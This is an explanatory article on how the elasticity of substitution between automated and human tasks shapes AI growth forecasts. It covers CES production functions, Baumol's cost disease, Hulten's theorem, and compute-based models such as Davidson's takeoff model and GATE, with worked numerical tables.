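# The elasticity of substitution between automated and human tasks in AI growth forecasts

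## Tasks, complementarity and the elasticity of substitution

Many economic forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) treat production as a set of tasks, which are units of work that people or machines can do, such as drafting a contract or welding a seam. The elasticity of substitution across tasks, written σ (sigma), measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Economists call the tasks complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

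If AI did half of all tasks almost for free while people carried on with the other half as before, the effect on total output would depend on the elasticity of substitution (σ), even with AI equally capable in every case. In a standard model, output would rise by about a third with σ at 0.3, nearly triple with σ at about 0.6, and have no upper limit with σ at 1 or more. *Comment on Barnett 2025* describes a forecast with a similar gap, in which people could do about 34 percent of tasks remotely and AI multiplies the remote workforce a thousandfold. Output reaches about 300 times today's level with σ at 10, but only 1.5 to 3 times with σ at 0.5.

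### Automation as a switch from labour to capital

In these models, a task is automated when it passes from labour to capital, which here covers machines, computers and software. In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), firms use whichever of the two does more of the task per dollar. A clerk who costs $30 an hour and processes 60 invoices in that time handles two per dollar. A machine that costs $5 an hour and processes 15 handles three per dollar, so the firm automates the task even though the machine is slower. The automated share, f, is the fraction of all tasks that have passed to capital.

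If machines improve smoothly, the firm switches from the clerk to the machine when the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. Productivity rises afterwards, because the machine now doing the task improves faster than people do.

The approach goes back to a 1998 model by the economist Joseph Zeira, in which output is the product of the tasks, each raised to a fixed power (the Cobb-Douglas form, where σ equals 1). Labour performs each task until it is automated, after which a unit of capital can do it. In the model, capital's share of income equals the sum of the powers on the automated tasks, and the economy grows faster in the long run as machines take over more tasks. Yet automation has gone on since the Industrial Revolution, and both the growth rate and the capital share in the United States stayed fairly steady for most of the twentieth century.

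Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo suggested in 2016 that people may invent new tasks for labour as quickly as they automate old ones, which would hold the automated share constant. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in their 2019 book chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, instead kept the range of tasks fixed and made the tasks complements, so that automated tasks become cheaper and their share of total spending shrinks even as machines take over more tasks. Most AI forecasts that rely on σ build on this version.

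Jones and Tonetti assume a fixed range of tasks, even though jobs such as repairing computers did not exist a century ago. They reconcile the two by defining tasks broadly. Farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now with a tractor that steers by satellite, so the procedure has changed but the task has not. They also have a technical reason for keeping the range fixed. When tasks are complements, each necessary task requires some labour or capital, so adding one can lower output.

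### The CES production function

A production function is a formula that turns inputs into output. The one in most of these models has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES), meaning that σ is the same whatever the proportions in which the tasks are combined. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the literature, write it as

$$Y=\left(\int_0^1 Y_i^{\,\rho}\,di\right)^{1/\rho}$$

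Here Y is total output, and Yᵢ is the amount performed of task i, where i is the task's position on a line from 0 to 1. The integral adds up the contributions of all the tasks. Machines do the tasks from 0 to f and people do the rest. This version weights every task equally, whereas Jones and Tonetti give each task its own weight and multiply the whole expression by a term for general productivity.

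The exponent ρ (rho) is the substitution parameter. It carries the same information as σ on a different scale:

$$\sigma=\frac{1}{1-\rho}\qquad\text{or}\qquad \rho=1-\frac{1}{\sigma}$$

Some papers report one and some the other, which makes their assumptions look further apart or closer together than they are. σ is the percentage by which buyers increase the quantity they use of one task relative to another when its relative price falls by 1 percent.

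Two tasks are enough to show what the parameter does. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) uses such a case for a single job, with equal weights:

$$Y=\left(\tfrac12 Y_1^{\,\rho}+\tfrac12 Y_2^{\,\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

Suppose the job is to produce contracts, where task 1 is drafting and task 2 is checking. One unit of each task gives one unit of output at every value of σ. AI then multiplies drafting by 100 and leaves checking unchanged.

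| σ | ρ | Output when drafting is 100 and checking is 1 | Ceiling as drafting grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | very large and negative | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | −2.33 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 0.61 | −0.65 | 2.69 | 2.90 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 0.5 | 30 | none |
| very large | near 1 | 50.5 | none |

With σ near 0, the two tasks are like left and right shoes, Trammell and Korinek's example of perfect complements, where ninety-nine extra left shoes are useless without matching right ones. At σ = 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. Output is then the square root of drafting times checking, so a hundredfold increase in one task raises output tenfold. When σ is very large, drafting can replace checking almost unit for unit, and output is close to the plain average of the two amounts.

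Output has a ceiling in the upper rows because ρ is negative when σ is below 1, and a large number raised to a negative power is close to zero. At ρ = −1, for instance, the drafting term is one half divided by the amount of drafting. As drafting grows, that term shrinks toward zero, leaving only the checking term, and output approaches its ceiling of 2. When ρ is positive, the drafting term grows without limit, and so does output. The table also shows that at σ = 0.3 a hundredfold increase in drafting already yields practically all the output that infinite drafting would give.

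Jones and Tonetti write their version without the weights of one half, so total output can never exceed the amount of the scarcest task. They call tasks that limit output in this way "weak links", though "bottleneck tasks" is the more common name. The proportional gain from unlimited drafting is the same in both versions. When tasks lie on a continuous line, any single task is too small to matter, so the claim applies to groups of tasks. Unlimited output of any group short of the whole still leaves total output finite. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) applies the idea to software, which makes up about 2 percent of the US economy. If all software cost nothing, the economy would get only a limited boost.

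The same formula explains the wide range in the Barnett forecast. If 34 percent of the tasks increase a thousandfold and the other 66 percent stay the same, the function returns about 303 at σ = 10 and about 1.5 at σ = 0.5. Nearly all of the larger figure comes from assuming that the plentiful tasks can substitute for the scarce ones. A reader who doubts that a thousand times more remote work could replace nursing, plumbing and construction has no reason to accept that figure, however capable the AI is.

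### Cost shares and the Baumol effect

The cost share of a task is the fraction of total spending on inputs that goes to it. When a task gets cheaper, the lower cost per unit reduces its share, but buyers also use more units, which raises it. The elasticity of substitution, σ, determines which effect is larger. Suppose drafting and checking each take half of a firm's spending, and the price of drafting then falls to a hundredth of the price of checking. The share of drafting drops below 4 percent at σ = 0.3 and to 14 percent at σ = 0.61, stays at one half at σ = 1, and rises to 99 percent at σ = 2. If tasks are complements, a task that machines do extremely well can therefore become a small part of the economy.

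Computers may be an example of this. Jones and Tonetti report that the share of income in the US private business sector that goes to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, while computing power grew enormously. That fits a σ below 1. It isn't a clean test, since the share also depends on how many tasks firms have handed to computers. But the share fell even though the spread of computers to new tasks should have raised it.

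William Baumol made the general argument in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967), long before anyone applied it to AI. He divided the economy into a sector where output per hour grows steadily, such as manufacturing, and a sector where it hardly grows, such as teaching or live music. A half-hour piece for horn quintet takes two and a half hours of labour, and audiences don't want it performed in less. Workers can move between sectors, so wages in the two rise together in the long run. If wages and productivity in manufacturing both grow by 2 percent a year, the cost of making a manufactured good stays the same. The quintet's wages also rise by 2 percent a year, but its output per hour does not, so the cost of a concert rises at that rate for as long as the process continues.

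Growth depends on whether people keep buying the slow sector's output. Take 100 workers, 50 in each sector, each making one unit a year, and suppose consumers insist on equal amounts of both goods. Productivity in the fast sector grows by 2 percent a year, so it quadruples in 70 years. To keep the amounts equal, 80 workers must then be in the slow sector, making 80 units, while the other 20 make 80 units in the fast one. Output of each good has risen by only 60 percent, from 50 to 80. The slow sector's share of total cost has risen from 50 to 80 percent, and annual growth has slowed from 1 percent to 0.4 percent. Growth keeps falling towards zero because output of each good can never exceed 100, the amount the slow sector would make if it employed all 100 workers.

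This is the Baumol effect, in which slowly improving activities become relatively more expensive, absorb a growing share of cost, and pull the whole economy's growth towards their own rate. Baumol did not use σ, but his case of fixed proportions corresponds to σ = 0. He also considered consumers who keep their spending on the two goods in a constant ratio, which corresponds to σ = 1. In that case no workers need to move, and the slow sector's output falls towards zero relative to the fast sector's. For values in between, some workers move to the slow sector, but its relative output still falls. At σ = 0.3, the same 70 years would take the slow sector's share of workers and of cost from 50 to about 73 percent.

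The historical record looks like such a mixture. Nordhaus (2008), in *Baumol's Diseases*, studied US industries from 1948 to 2001 and found that the stagnant ones had rising relative prices and falling relative output, and that their growing share of the economy lowered overall productivity growth. Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi (2022), in *Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease*, also conclude that this mechanism contributed importantly to the postwar slowdown in US productivity growth. Neither finding directly gives a value of σ, because people also spend more on education and other services as they grow richer, as Baumol noted, and that would raise the slow sector's share whatever the elasticity.

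In the case of AI, the automated tasks correspond to manufacturing and the human tasks to the horn quintet, except that automation can move a task from the slow group to the fast one. Aghion and colleagues therefore describe a race in which each newly automated task raises the machines' share of spending, while the falling price of what machines already do lowers it.

### Substitution within a task and between tasks

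A model can make AI a perfect substitute for workers within a task and still have an elasticity of substitution well below 1 between tasks. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of inverting matrices, a routine calculation on tables of numbers. Computers do this very quickly, but a person must still decide which matrix to invert. Computer and person are interchangeable for the inversion itself, and anyone would choose the computer, but extra inversions cannot replace the person's decision.

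Jones and Tonetti put both relations into one model. Within task i, the amount performed is simply what capital produces plus what labour produces:

$$Y_i=a_iK_i+b_iL_i$$

Kᵢ and Lᵢ are the capital and labour used on the task, and aᵢ and bᵢ are how much of the task one unit of each can do. Because the two terms add, capital can replace labour completely, at a fixed rate of bᵢ/aᵢ units of capital per unit of labour. The CES function then combines the finished tasks, and σ applies only at that stage. Perfect substitution within a task is a common simplification, but it is not necessary. Aghion and colleagues mention an alternative in which every good needs both capital and labour, and automating a good gives capital a larger role.

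When σ is low, improving a machine for an already automated task adds to something plentiful, while automating a task that humans still do can relieve a bottleneck. If machines can do every task, no human bottleneck remains, and σ no longer limits how far capital can replace labour. In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model that links spending on computing power to automation and output, uneven productivity growth creates bottlenecks until automation is complete, when AI becomes a perfect substitute for all human labour.

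The capital–labour elasticity also causes confusion because it is easier to measure than σ. It measures how far a firm, an industry or a whole economy replaces labour with capital when wages rise relative to the cost of machines. Part of that response is a shift towards tasks that machines already do, and σ governs this part. The rest comes from automating tasks that were not quite worth automating at the old wage. Jones and Tonetti show that the capital–labour elasticity in their model would equal σ if the set of automated tasks stayed fixed, and that it exceeds σ once firms can automate more. A measured capital–labour elasticity of 0.5 would then imply a σ of at most 0.5.

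The elasticity also depends on the level of aggregation. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), every firm combines its inputs in fixed proportions, so no firm can substitute the labour of managing AI for manual labour. Under some further assumptions, however, the firms in aggregate behave like a CES function with an elasticity between 0 and 1. The σ for tasks inside one job, like drafting and checking, therefore need not match the σ for an entire economy, even when two papers use the same symbol and formula.

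## How much output rises when only some tasks are automated

When tasks are complements and machines can do a share f of them in unlimited quantity, the ceiling on output depends on f, σ, and whether displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. Whether they move often matters as much as whether σ is low or moderate.

### Two ceilings

Start with equally weighted tasks, one unit of labour on each, and total output of one. Let Yₐ be the amount of each automated task and Yₕ the amount of each human task. The CES function then has two terms:

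$$Y=\left(f\,Y_a^{\,\rho}+(1-f)\,Y_h^{\,\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

As in the contract example, the first term shrinks to zero as Yₐ grows. If the people on the remaining tasks work as before, Yₕ stays at 1 and only the weight 1 − f is left:

$$Y=(1-f)^{1/\rho}=\left(\frac{1}{1-f}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

The second step only replaces ρ with 1 − 1/σ.

This formula gives the displaced workers nothing useful to do. They either stay at tasks that machines already do without limit, or they stop working. Suppose instead that they spread evenly over the remaining tasks and do them as well as the people already there. Each human task then gets 1/(1 − f) times as much labour, and output rises by that factor again:

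$$Y=\frac{1}{1-f}\left(\frac{1}{1-f}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}=\left(\frac{1}{1-f}\right)^{1/(1-\sigma)}$$

Moving workers from automated tasks to the remaining ones raises output by the same extra factor at every σ. In the contract firm example, half the staff draft, half check, and σ is near 0. Unlimited drafting by machine adds nothing to output if the drafters sit idle, but output doubles if they all become checkers.

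The author calculated the table below from the two formulas. It shows output as a multiple of its starting level, and the last row shows the automated share at which output doubles. The value 0.61 is rounded from 0.606, which corresponds to ρ = −0.65.

| Automated share f | σ = 0.3, workers stay | σ = 0.3, workers move | σ = 0.5, workers stay | σ = 0.5, workers move | σ = 0.61, workers stay | σ = 0.61, workers move |
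|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.16 | 1.11 | 1.23 | 1.18 | 1.31 |
| 25% | 1.13 | 1.51 | 1.33 | 1.78 | 1.56 | 2.08 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2.69 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 2.90 | 5.81 |
| 75% | 1.81 | 7.25 | 4.00 | 16.0 | 8.44 | 33.8 |
| 90% | 2.68 | 26.8 | 10.0 | 100 | 34.6 | 346 |
| 95% | 3.61 | 72.2 | 20.0 | 400 | 100 | 2,010 |
| Share needed to double output | 80% | 38% | 50% | 29% | 36% | 24% |

Each time the number of tasks left to humans halves, output rises by the same factor. At σ = 0.3, if workers don't move from automated tasks to the remaining ones, automating the first 50 percent of tasks raises output by 35 percent, and so does going from 90 to 95 percent. A forecaster who expects machines to do 90 percent of tasks expects humans to do twice as many as one who expects 95 percent, though the two may think they nearly agree.

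The columns also show why papers with similar assumptions can report very different numbers. Jones and Tonetti use the first formula for unlimited automation of 95 percent of tasks, which gives a gain of about 3.6 times at their σ of 0.3. Elsewhere in the paper, they use the second exponent to describe how labour becomes more productive as it concentrates on fewer tasks. With that exponent, the same 95 percent gives a gain of 72 times.

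Actual economies fall between the two cases, probably closer to the first in the early years. The second formula assumes that a displaced copywriter is a fully competent nurse or electrician from the first day. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, models the move as a job search that takes time. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Wages in cognitive occupations end up 11.5 percent below their path without AI, while wages elsewhere end up 34 percent above theirs. Completely free movement between occupations would close that gap. Models that calculate output from computing power, such as *GATE*, also need an assumption about how easily workers move.

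### Counting tasks and counting costs

Nobody has an agreed list of all the tasks in an economy, which makes f hard to observe. Jones and Tonetti therefore restate the first ceiling in terms of s, the share of total cost that goes to the automated tasks beforehand:

$$\frac{Y_{\text{after}}}{Y_{\text{before}}}=\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}\approx 1+\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}\,s$$

The approximation holds when s is small. The percentage gain is then roughly equal to the cost share at σ = 0.5 and to three times the cost share at σ = 0.75.

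Software accounts for about 2 percent of costs. Making it infinitely productive would raise GDP by less than 1 percent at σ = 0.3, about 2 percent at σ = 0.5, and about 6 percent at σ = 0.75. For cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do at a computer, Jones and Tonetti use a share of one third of GDP, which is half of labour's two-thirds share. They calculate that unlimited cognitive labour would raise GDP by 18 percent at σ = 0.3 (the formula gives nearer 19) and by 50 percent at σ = 0.5. At σ = 0.75, GDP would be more than three times its current level.

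The cost share s equals the task share f only if all tasks start out equally plentiful, although the formulas that use them have the same form. Suppose σ is 0.5, and an economy has four units of each task in one half and one unit of each task in the other. Output is 1.6. The plentiful half accounts for 20 percent of spending and the scarce half for 80 percent, because spending concentrates on scarce tasks when tasks are complements. Unlimited amounts of the plentiful half would raise output to 2, a gain of 25 percent, while unlimited amounts of the scarce half would raise it to 8, five times its original level. The formula with s gives both results correctly, but the formula with f gives a doubling in each case because each group is half of all tasks.

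Counting automated tasks and measuring their share of costs give very different results in practice. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to label lists of tasks and estimated from the labels that machines did about 81 percent of tasks in the US private business sector in 2023. Capital received only 42 percent of the sector's income. If all the machines already in use became infinitely productive, output at σ = 0.3 would double according to the task count, but rise by about 26 percent if capital's 42 percent share is used instead. The smaller figure is better here because it accounts for how plentiful the machines' tasks already are. It depends on competitive markets, in which firms pay for each task what it adds to output.

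The 18 percent figure also assumes that nothing else changes, so the people who did cognitive work do not take up other work. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks and doubled the labour there, while machines stayed where they were, output would rise by about 48 percent at σ = 0.3 and double at σ = 0.5. Barnett's forecast for remote work, published by Epoch AI, ranges from a doubling of the economy in its most conservative scenario to more than tenfold growth in its optimistic one. If no workers moved, σ would have to be about 0.63 for unlimited output from a third of the economy to double the total. The conservative scenario therefore does not require remote work to be a good substitute for physical work.

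### A hundredfold level effect

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use the second formula to argue that partial automation could be enough for explosive growth. Even a level effect, which is a one-time rise in output rather than a lasting rise in the growth rate, would push annual growth above 30 percent if it were large enough and happened within a few years. Their model economy has a fixed stock of inputs that can go to any task. AI makes 90 percent of tasks unlimited, and all the inputs move to the other 10 percent. With σ at 0.5 (ρ = −1), output rises a hundredfold. Spread over ten years, that is growth of about 58 percent a year. Average growth would fall below 30 percent only if the rise took more than 17 years.

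Jones and Tonetti find that unlimited cognitive labour raises output by only 50 percent at the same σ. The two papers assume different amounts of automation, and only Erdil and Besiroglu let inputs move to the tasks that remain. A lower σ doesn't close much of the gap. Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation still gives about a 27-fold increase at σ = 0.3, and a tenfold increase with perfect complements, because the remaining tasks then get ten times the inputs. They suggest that ρ below about −2 would block massive increases in output, but their own formula gives a 32-fold increase at exactly −2. The assumption that 90 percent of tasks are automated is a larger source of uncertainty than σ.

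They concede that they have no good information about the share of tasks that could not be automated, and they see no obvious reason within the argument why it should be less than 25 percent. At 25 percent, output would rise sixteenfold instead of a hundredfold. They also admit that the rise could take so long that growth never becomes explosive. Jones and Tonetti examine that possibility in growth simulations where the automated share of tasks rises gradually.

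Another weakness is that their example assumes unlimited input from AI. If AI supplied only ten times the old input to each automated task, output would rise tenfold. With a hundred times the old input it would rise about 53-fold, and with a thousand times about 92-fold. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the computing hardware in the world could run at most 100 million simulated workers. That is far too few to come near the unlimited case, though more and better chips would change that.

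The approximation also breaks down as σ approaches 1. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the capital–labour elasticity as a guide to σ. With 90 percent of tasks automated, their formula implies that output rises by a factor of between about 66 and about 49 million. No plausible quantity of AI would raise output by anything close to the upper figure, so forecasters need to specify the quantity of AI when σ is near 1. Erdil and Besiroglu regard the level-effect argument as less robust than their other arguments for explosive growth, which rely on AI systems that can replace people across the economy.

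### When more intelligence stops helping

*(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) models the ceiling more concretely. It divides the economy into an intelligence sector, for work that can be done remotely, and a physical sector, for work that needs someone or something physically present. Surgery and classroom teaching belong to the physical sector, however much thought they require. Each sector combines labour with its own kind of capital, and workers move freely between the two. A CES function with σ below 1 combines the two sectors' outputs.

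AI can fully replace people in the intelligence sector. As that sector's output grows, physical production becomes the bottleneck, and each further unit of AI adds less than the one before. Kording, a neuroscientist, gave Penn Today the example of restacking books on a table. A more intelligent person could probably do it faster, but moving the books by hand still takes some minimum time.

Workers who leave the intelligence sector raise physical output, but by less than the second ceiling formula suggests, because they share a limited stock of physical capital. In Kording and Marinescu's baseline simulation, wages first rise with automation, as cheap intelligence makes everyone more productive, and later fall as workers crowd into the physical sector. If AI capital doubles every six months, wages instead rise throughout the automation phase and level off some time after AI has replaced everyone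 in the intelligence sector.

The saturation follows from the σ they chose, and it disappears when they let the two sectors be substitutes. They took this σ from estimates of how easily manufacturers replace labour with capital, which don't measure how far better thinking can replace physical work. They also cite evidence that people with higher IQs are not proportionately more successful, and that the steep fall in the cost of computing contributed only moderately to growth. Both observations fit a σ below 1, but the first concerns differences among people, and the second, like computers' share of income, also depends on how many tasks computers took over. The model does give a reason to apply different elasticities to different kinds of work, whereas most task models use a single σ throughout.

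### Small savings and Hulten's theorem

Most near-term forecasts assume that AI makes a limited set of tasks perhaps a third cheaper, and in that case σ has very little influence on productivity. This follows from Hulten's theorem, published by the economist Charles Hulten in 1978. For a small fall in the cost of some tasks, the gain in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) equals those tasks' share of total costs times the percentage saving, whatever the value of σ.

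If tasks that take 5 percent of all spending become 10 percent cheaper, total cost falls by 0.5 percent, and the same resources can produce about 0.5 percent more. Firms will also shift towards the cheaper tasks, and σ measures how far. But this shift adds almost nothing to output at first, because firms were already using each task up to the point where the last dollar spent on it added as much as a dollar spent elsewhere. Korinek and colleagues note that the theorem holds for any technology with constant returns to scale in an efficient economy, so it does not require a CES function.

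With a CES function, the exact gain is easy to compute for savings of any size. If the automated tasks have a cost share of s and their cost falls to a fraction r of its old level, productivity rises by the factor

$$\left(1-s+s\,r^{\,1-\sigma}\right)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

As r goes to zero, this becomes the second ceiling formula with s in place of f, because labour and capital are free to move. The next table, again the author's arithmetic, applies it to tasks with a 5 percent cost share.

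| Fall in the cost of the tasks | Gain at σ = 0.3 | Gain at σ = 0.61 | Gain at σ = 1 | Gain at σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.51% | 0.52% | 0.53% | 0.56% |
| 50% | 2.8% | 3.1% | 3.5% | 5.0% |
| 90% | 6.0% | 8.0% | 12% | 45% |
| 99% | 7.3% | 11% | 26% | 495% |

Whether tasks are complements or substitutes barely affects the output gain when the saving is 10 percent, but changes it by a factor of nearly 70 when the saving is 99 percent.

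Korinek and colleagues consider an intermediate case, their "substantial" scenario for the start of 2030. In it, AI affects 30 percent of the tasks that people do, and firms use it for 40 percent of the instances of those tasks. AI lowers the cost of each of those instances by 0.45 on a logarithmic scale, or about 36 percent. Labour receives 60 percent of income. The theorem gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, a productivity gain of about 3 percent. The exact solution, with σ = 0.5, is 0.029.

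The approximation stays fairly close to the full model even in their extreme scenario. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online comparison of forecasts, lists a gain of 14.4 percent from the simple product and 13.4 percent from the full model. GDP rises by more in that scenario, 32 percent, because the economy also adds capital as machines take over work. Hulten's theorem does not cover this further rise, which depends on σ.

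Two forecasts in a well-known dispute about AI and productivity differ by a factor of about ten, for reasons that have almost nothing to do with σ. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu forecast that AI would raise total factor productivity by 0.66 percent over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula that year and got 6.8 percent, or 0.68 points a year. The formula multiplies four inputs, which the MIT Stone Center lists for both forecasts: the share of GDP made up of tasks exposed to AI, the share of those tasks that firms will find profitable to automate, the share of the cost that AI saves, and a labour share. Acemoglu uses 20, 23, 27 and 53.5 percent, while Aghion and Bunel use 60, 50, 40 and 57 percent. The largest difference is in the share of GDP exposed to AI.

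Putting the same inputs into the exact CES formula confirms that the value of σ cannot decide between the two forecasts. As σ rises from 0.3 to 1, Acemoglu's ten-year gain rises from 0.70 to 0.78 percent, and Aghion and Bunel's from 7.8 to 9.1 percent. (These figures are slightly above the published ones because a 40 percent cut in cost lets the same money buy 67 percent more, which the simple product leaves out.) Choosing between the forecasts requires evidence on which tasks AI can do, how many of them firms will hand over, and how much money that saves.

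Forecasts about much more capable AI are harder to reconcile in this way because they involve large savings on many tasks. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, less about how fast AI will progress. Different beliefs about σ could explain this, but so could different beliefs about regulation, how fast firms adopt AI, or how many tasks will still need people.

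## When partial automation pays off in compute-based forecasting models

The ceiling formulas take as given the share of tasks that AI can do and how much AI labour goes to each. Compute-based forecasting models derive both from spending on computing. Their central quantity is effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a better algorithm does the same job with half the computation, effective compute doubles without any new chips. According to the studies that *GATE* draws on, algorithmic progress halves the computation needed for a given result roughly every 9 to 16 months.

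### Training AI or running it

An AI company can use its computers to train a new model or to run the models it already has. A larger training run produces a model that can do more kinds of work, which raises the automated share, f. Running models (inference) increases the amount of each automated task that gets done. The company only has to train a model once, since it can copy the finished model onto any number of machines, but inference uses computing power for every piece of work.

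Training compute and running compute are partly interchangeable. A model from a smaller training run can sometimes match a larger one by working longer on each problem, for instance by producing many candidate answers and picking the best. At *GATE*'s default settings, a hundredfold increase in running compute makes up for a training run that is ten times too small. The limit is a 100,000-fold increase, which makes up for a training run about 300 times too small. If the training run is smaller than that, automating the task requires more training compute.

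With σ below 1, extra running soon adds very little. Suppose that AI does 30 percent of tasks, that displaced workers have moved to the other 70 percent, and that σ is 0.61, *GATE*'s default. The owner of the computers can double the AI workforce on the tasks it already does. Alternatively, a better model could let the existing AI workforce spread over 31 percent of tasks. The CES formula gives these gains in output:

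| AI labour on each automated task, as a multiple of the human labour it replaced | Gain from doubling the AI workforce | Gain from spreading the same workforce over 31% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.3% | 2.3% |
| 100 | 1.5% | 3.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3.6% |

When AI supplies ten times the old labour, doubling the AI workforce gains more than automating one more percent of tasks. At a hundred times, the extra automation gains over twice as much as the doubling, even though the AI does no more work in total. The point at which automation starts to gain more depends on how much compute it takes to train the better model.

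### The value of the next automated task

When AI labour is abundant and displaced workers move freely, output is (1/(1 − f)) raised to the power 1/(1 − σ), as the second ceiling formula showed. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to f gives the proportional gain from automating slightly more:

$$\frac{d\ln Y}{df}=\frac{1}{(1-\sigma)(1-f)}$$

With σ at 0.61, this comes to 3.6 when f is 30 percent and 25 when f is 90 percent. Automating another 1 percent of all tasks therefore adds about 3.6 percent to output in the first case and about 25 percent in the second. The derivative describes a very small step, though, and it rises with f, so going from 90 to 91 percent adds 31 percent. The gain is larger at 90 percent because fewer human tasks remain, which makes 1 percent of all tasks a tenth of the human tasks rather than a seventieth.

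If displaced workers cannot move, the gain is smaller by the factor σ, or about 2.2 and 15 percent.

A lower σ reduces the value of automating the next task. At σ = 0.3, the two figures with free movement fall to 2 and 14 percent, because the plentiful output of a newly automated task compensates less for what is still scarce. The value of running more AI falls much further. In the example with a hundred times the old labour, doubling the AI workforce at σ = 0.3 adds less than a thousandth of a percent. Strong complementarity therefore favours training over running, though it lowers the returns to both.

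The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin also expect later automation to bring larger gains than earlier automation, though for other reasons. In Benzell and Fradkin (2025), *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about *GATE*, Benzell says that higher output leaves more to invest, which raises output again. Fradkin thinks that firms gain most when AI takes over the last human step in a production process, because they can then expand the whole process without hiring. Some processes could reach that point long before the economy as a whole does. The formula doesn't capture this because it treats all tasks alike. The gains may come earlier than the average share of automated tasks suggests if those tasks cluster in the same processes, but they come later if every process keeps one human step.

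Fradkin also gives an example of automation that adds almost nothing. Software now writes the podcast's transcripts, but without it the hosts probably wouldn't have made any.

### Davidson's takeoff model

In 2023 the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy published a report by Tom Davidson that estimates the time from when AI could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could do all of them. His best guess is that training AI that can do all of these tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI that can do 20 percent. He predicts that the transition will take about three years, according to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a summary by the blogger Scott Alexander. The effective compute used in training would then have to grow more than twentyfold a year.

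Such growth is conceivable in the model because economic growth and AI progress reinforce each other. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out the mathematics, which centers on three CES production functions adapted from the one by Aghion, Jones and Jones. They describe the production of goods and services, computer hardware research, and software research. Part of the output of goods and services pays for chips and research. Hardware research makes computing cheaper and software research makes each computation more effective, so both increase effective compute. Larger training runs then automate more tasks in all three activities. Epoch AI programmed the model and ran the simulations for Davidson's report. *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, also from Epoch AI, lets users change the settings.

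Each of the three functions can have its own bottlenecks, so takeoff is slower than it would be with Cobb-Douglas functions, where σ is 1. The tasks that AI cannot yet do include human work and work that needs equipment, such as running experiments. For goods and services, Davidson chose a substitution parameter under which bottlenecks limit output much more than in the Cobb-Douglas case. How far research tasks can replace one another is a separate question, with its own evidence.

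In goods production, a low elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) slows takeoff by limiting how much partial automation raises output. If AI supplies a hundred times the old labour on 20 percent of tasks and displaced workers move to the rest, output triples when σ is 1, rises by 72 percent when it is 0.61, and rises by 38 percent when it is 0.3. If society spends a fixed fraction of output on AI, the budget for chips and research grows in the same proportion.

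The effect on Davidson's measure is fairly small, however, because he measures takeoff by what AI can do, and output affects that only through the budget. The largest of those three budgets is 2.2 times the smallest, and effective compute, growing more than twentyfold a year, grows by that factor in about three months. The gap widens as automation proceeds. With 80 percent of tasks automated, the same calculation gives 55 times the original output at σ = 1 and 10 times at σ = 0.3. Even so, a forecaster who is badly wrong about σ for goods and services could still be roughly right about how fast AI improves, though their GDP forecast would be far off.

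### From compute to output in GATE

*GATE* has the same feedback between investment and automation, and borrows Davidson's idea of a gap in compute between the first tasks that AI automates and the last. The main difference is that a single imaginary planner makes the decisions. Each year the planner divides the world's output between consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital such as buildings, and divides computing between training AI and running it. The planner's goal is to make people's consumption over time as valuable as possible.

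The first step is the map from effective compute to the automated share. Compute is counted in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. The largest training run at the start of 2025 is set at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and AI that can do every task needs 10³⁶·⁵. That second figure comes from a 2020 estimate by Ajeya Cotra, who compared AI training with the human brain and with evolution, and users can set it anywhere from 10³³ to 10⁴¹. The automated share starts at 10 percent and stays there until effective compute reaches a threshold, which the default settings put about six factors of ten below the requirement for full automation. Between the two points, the share rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

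$$f=0.1+0.9\times\frac{\log_{10}C-30.6}{36.5-30.6}$$

Here C is the compute used in the largest training run, adjusted upwards because using more compute to run a model can extend what it can do. Each tenfold increase in C automates roughly another 15 percent of tasks. The automated share is a little over 30 percent at 10³² FLOP and a little over 60 percent at 10³⁴. The planner can affect when tasks become automatable but not their order, which runs strictly from the simplest to the most complex. In practice, AI companies could target the tasks that most limit output.

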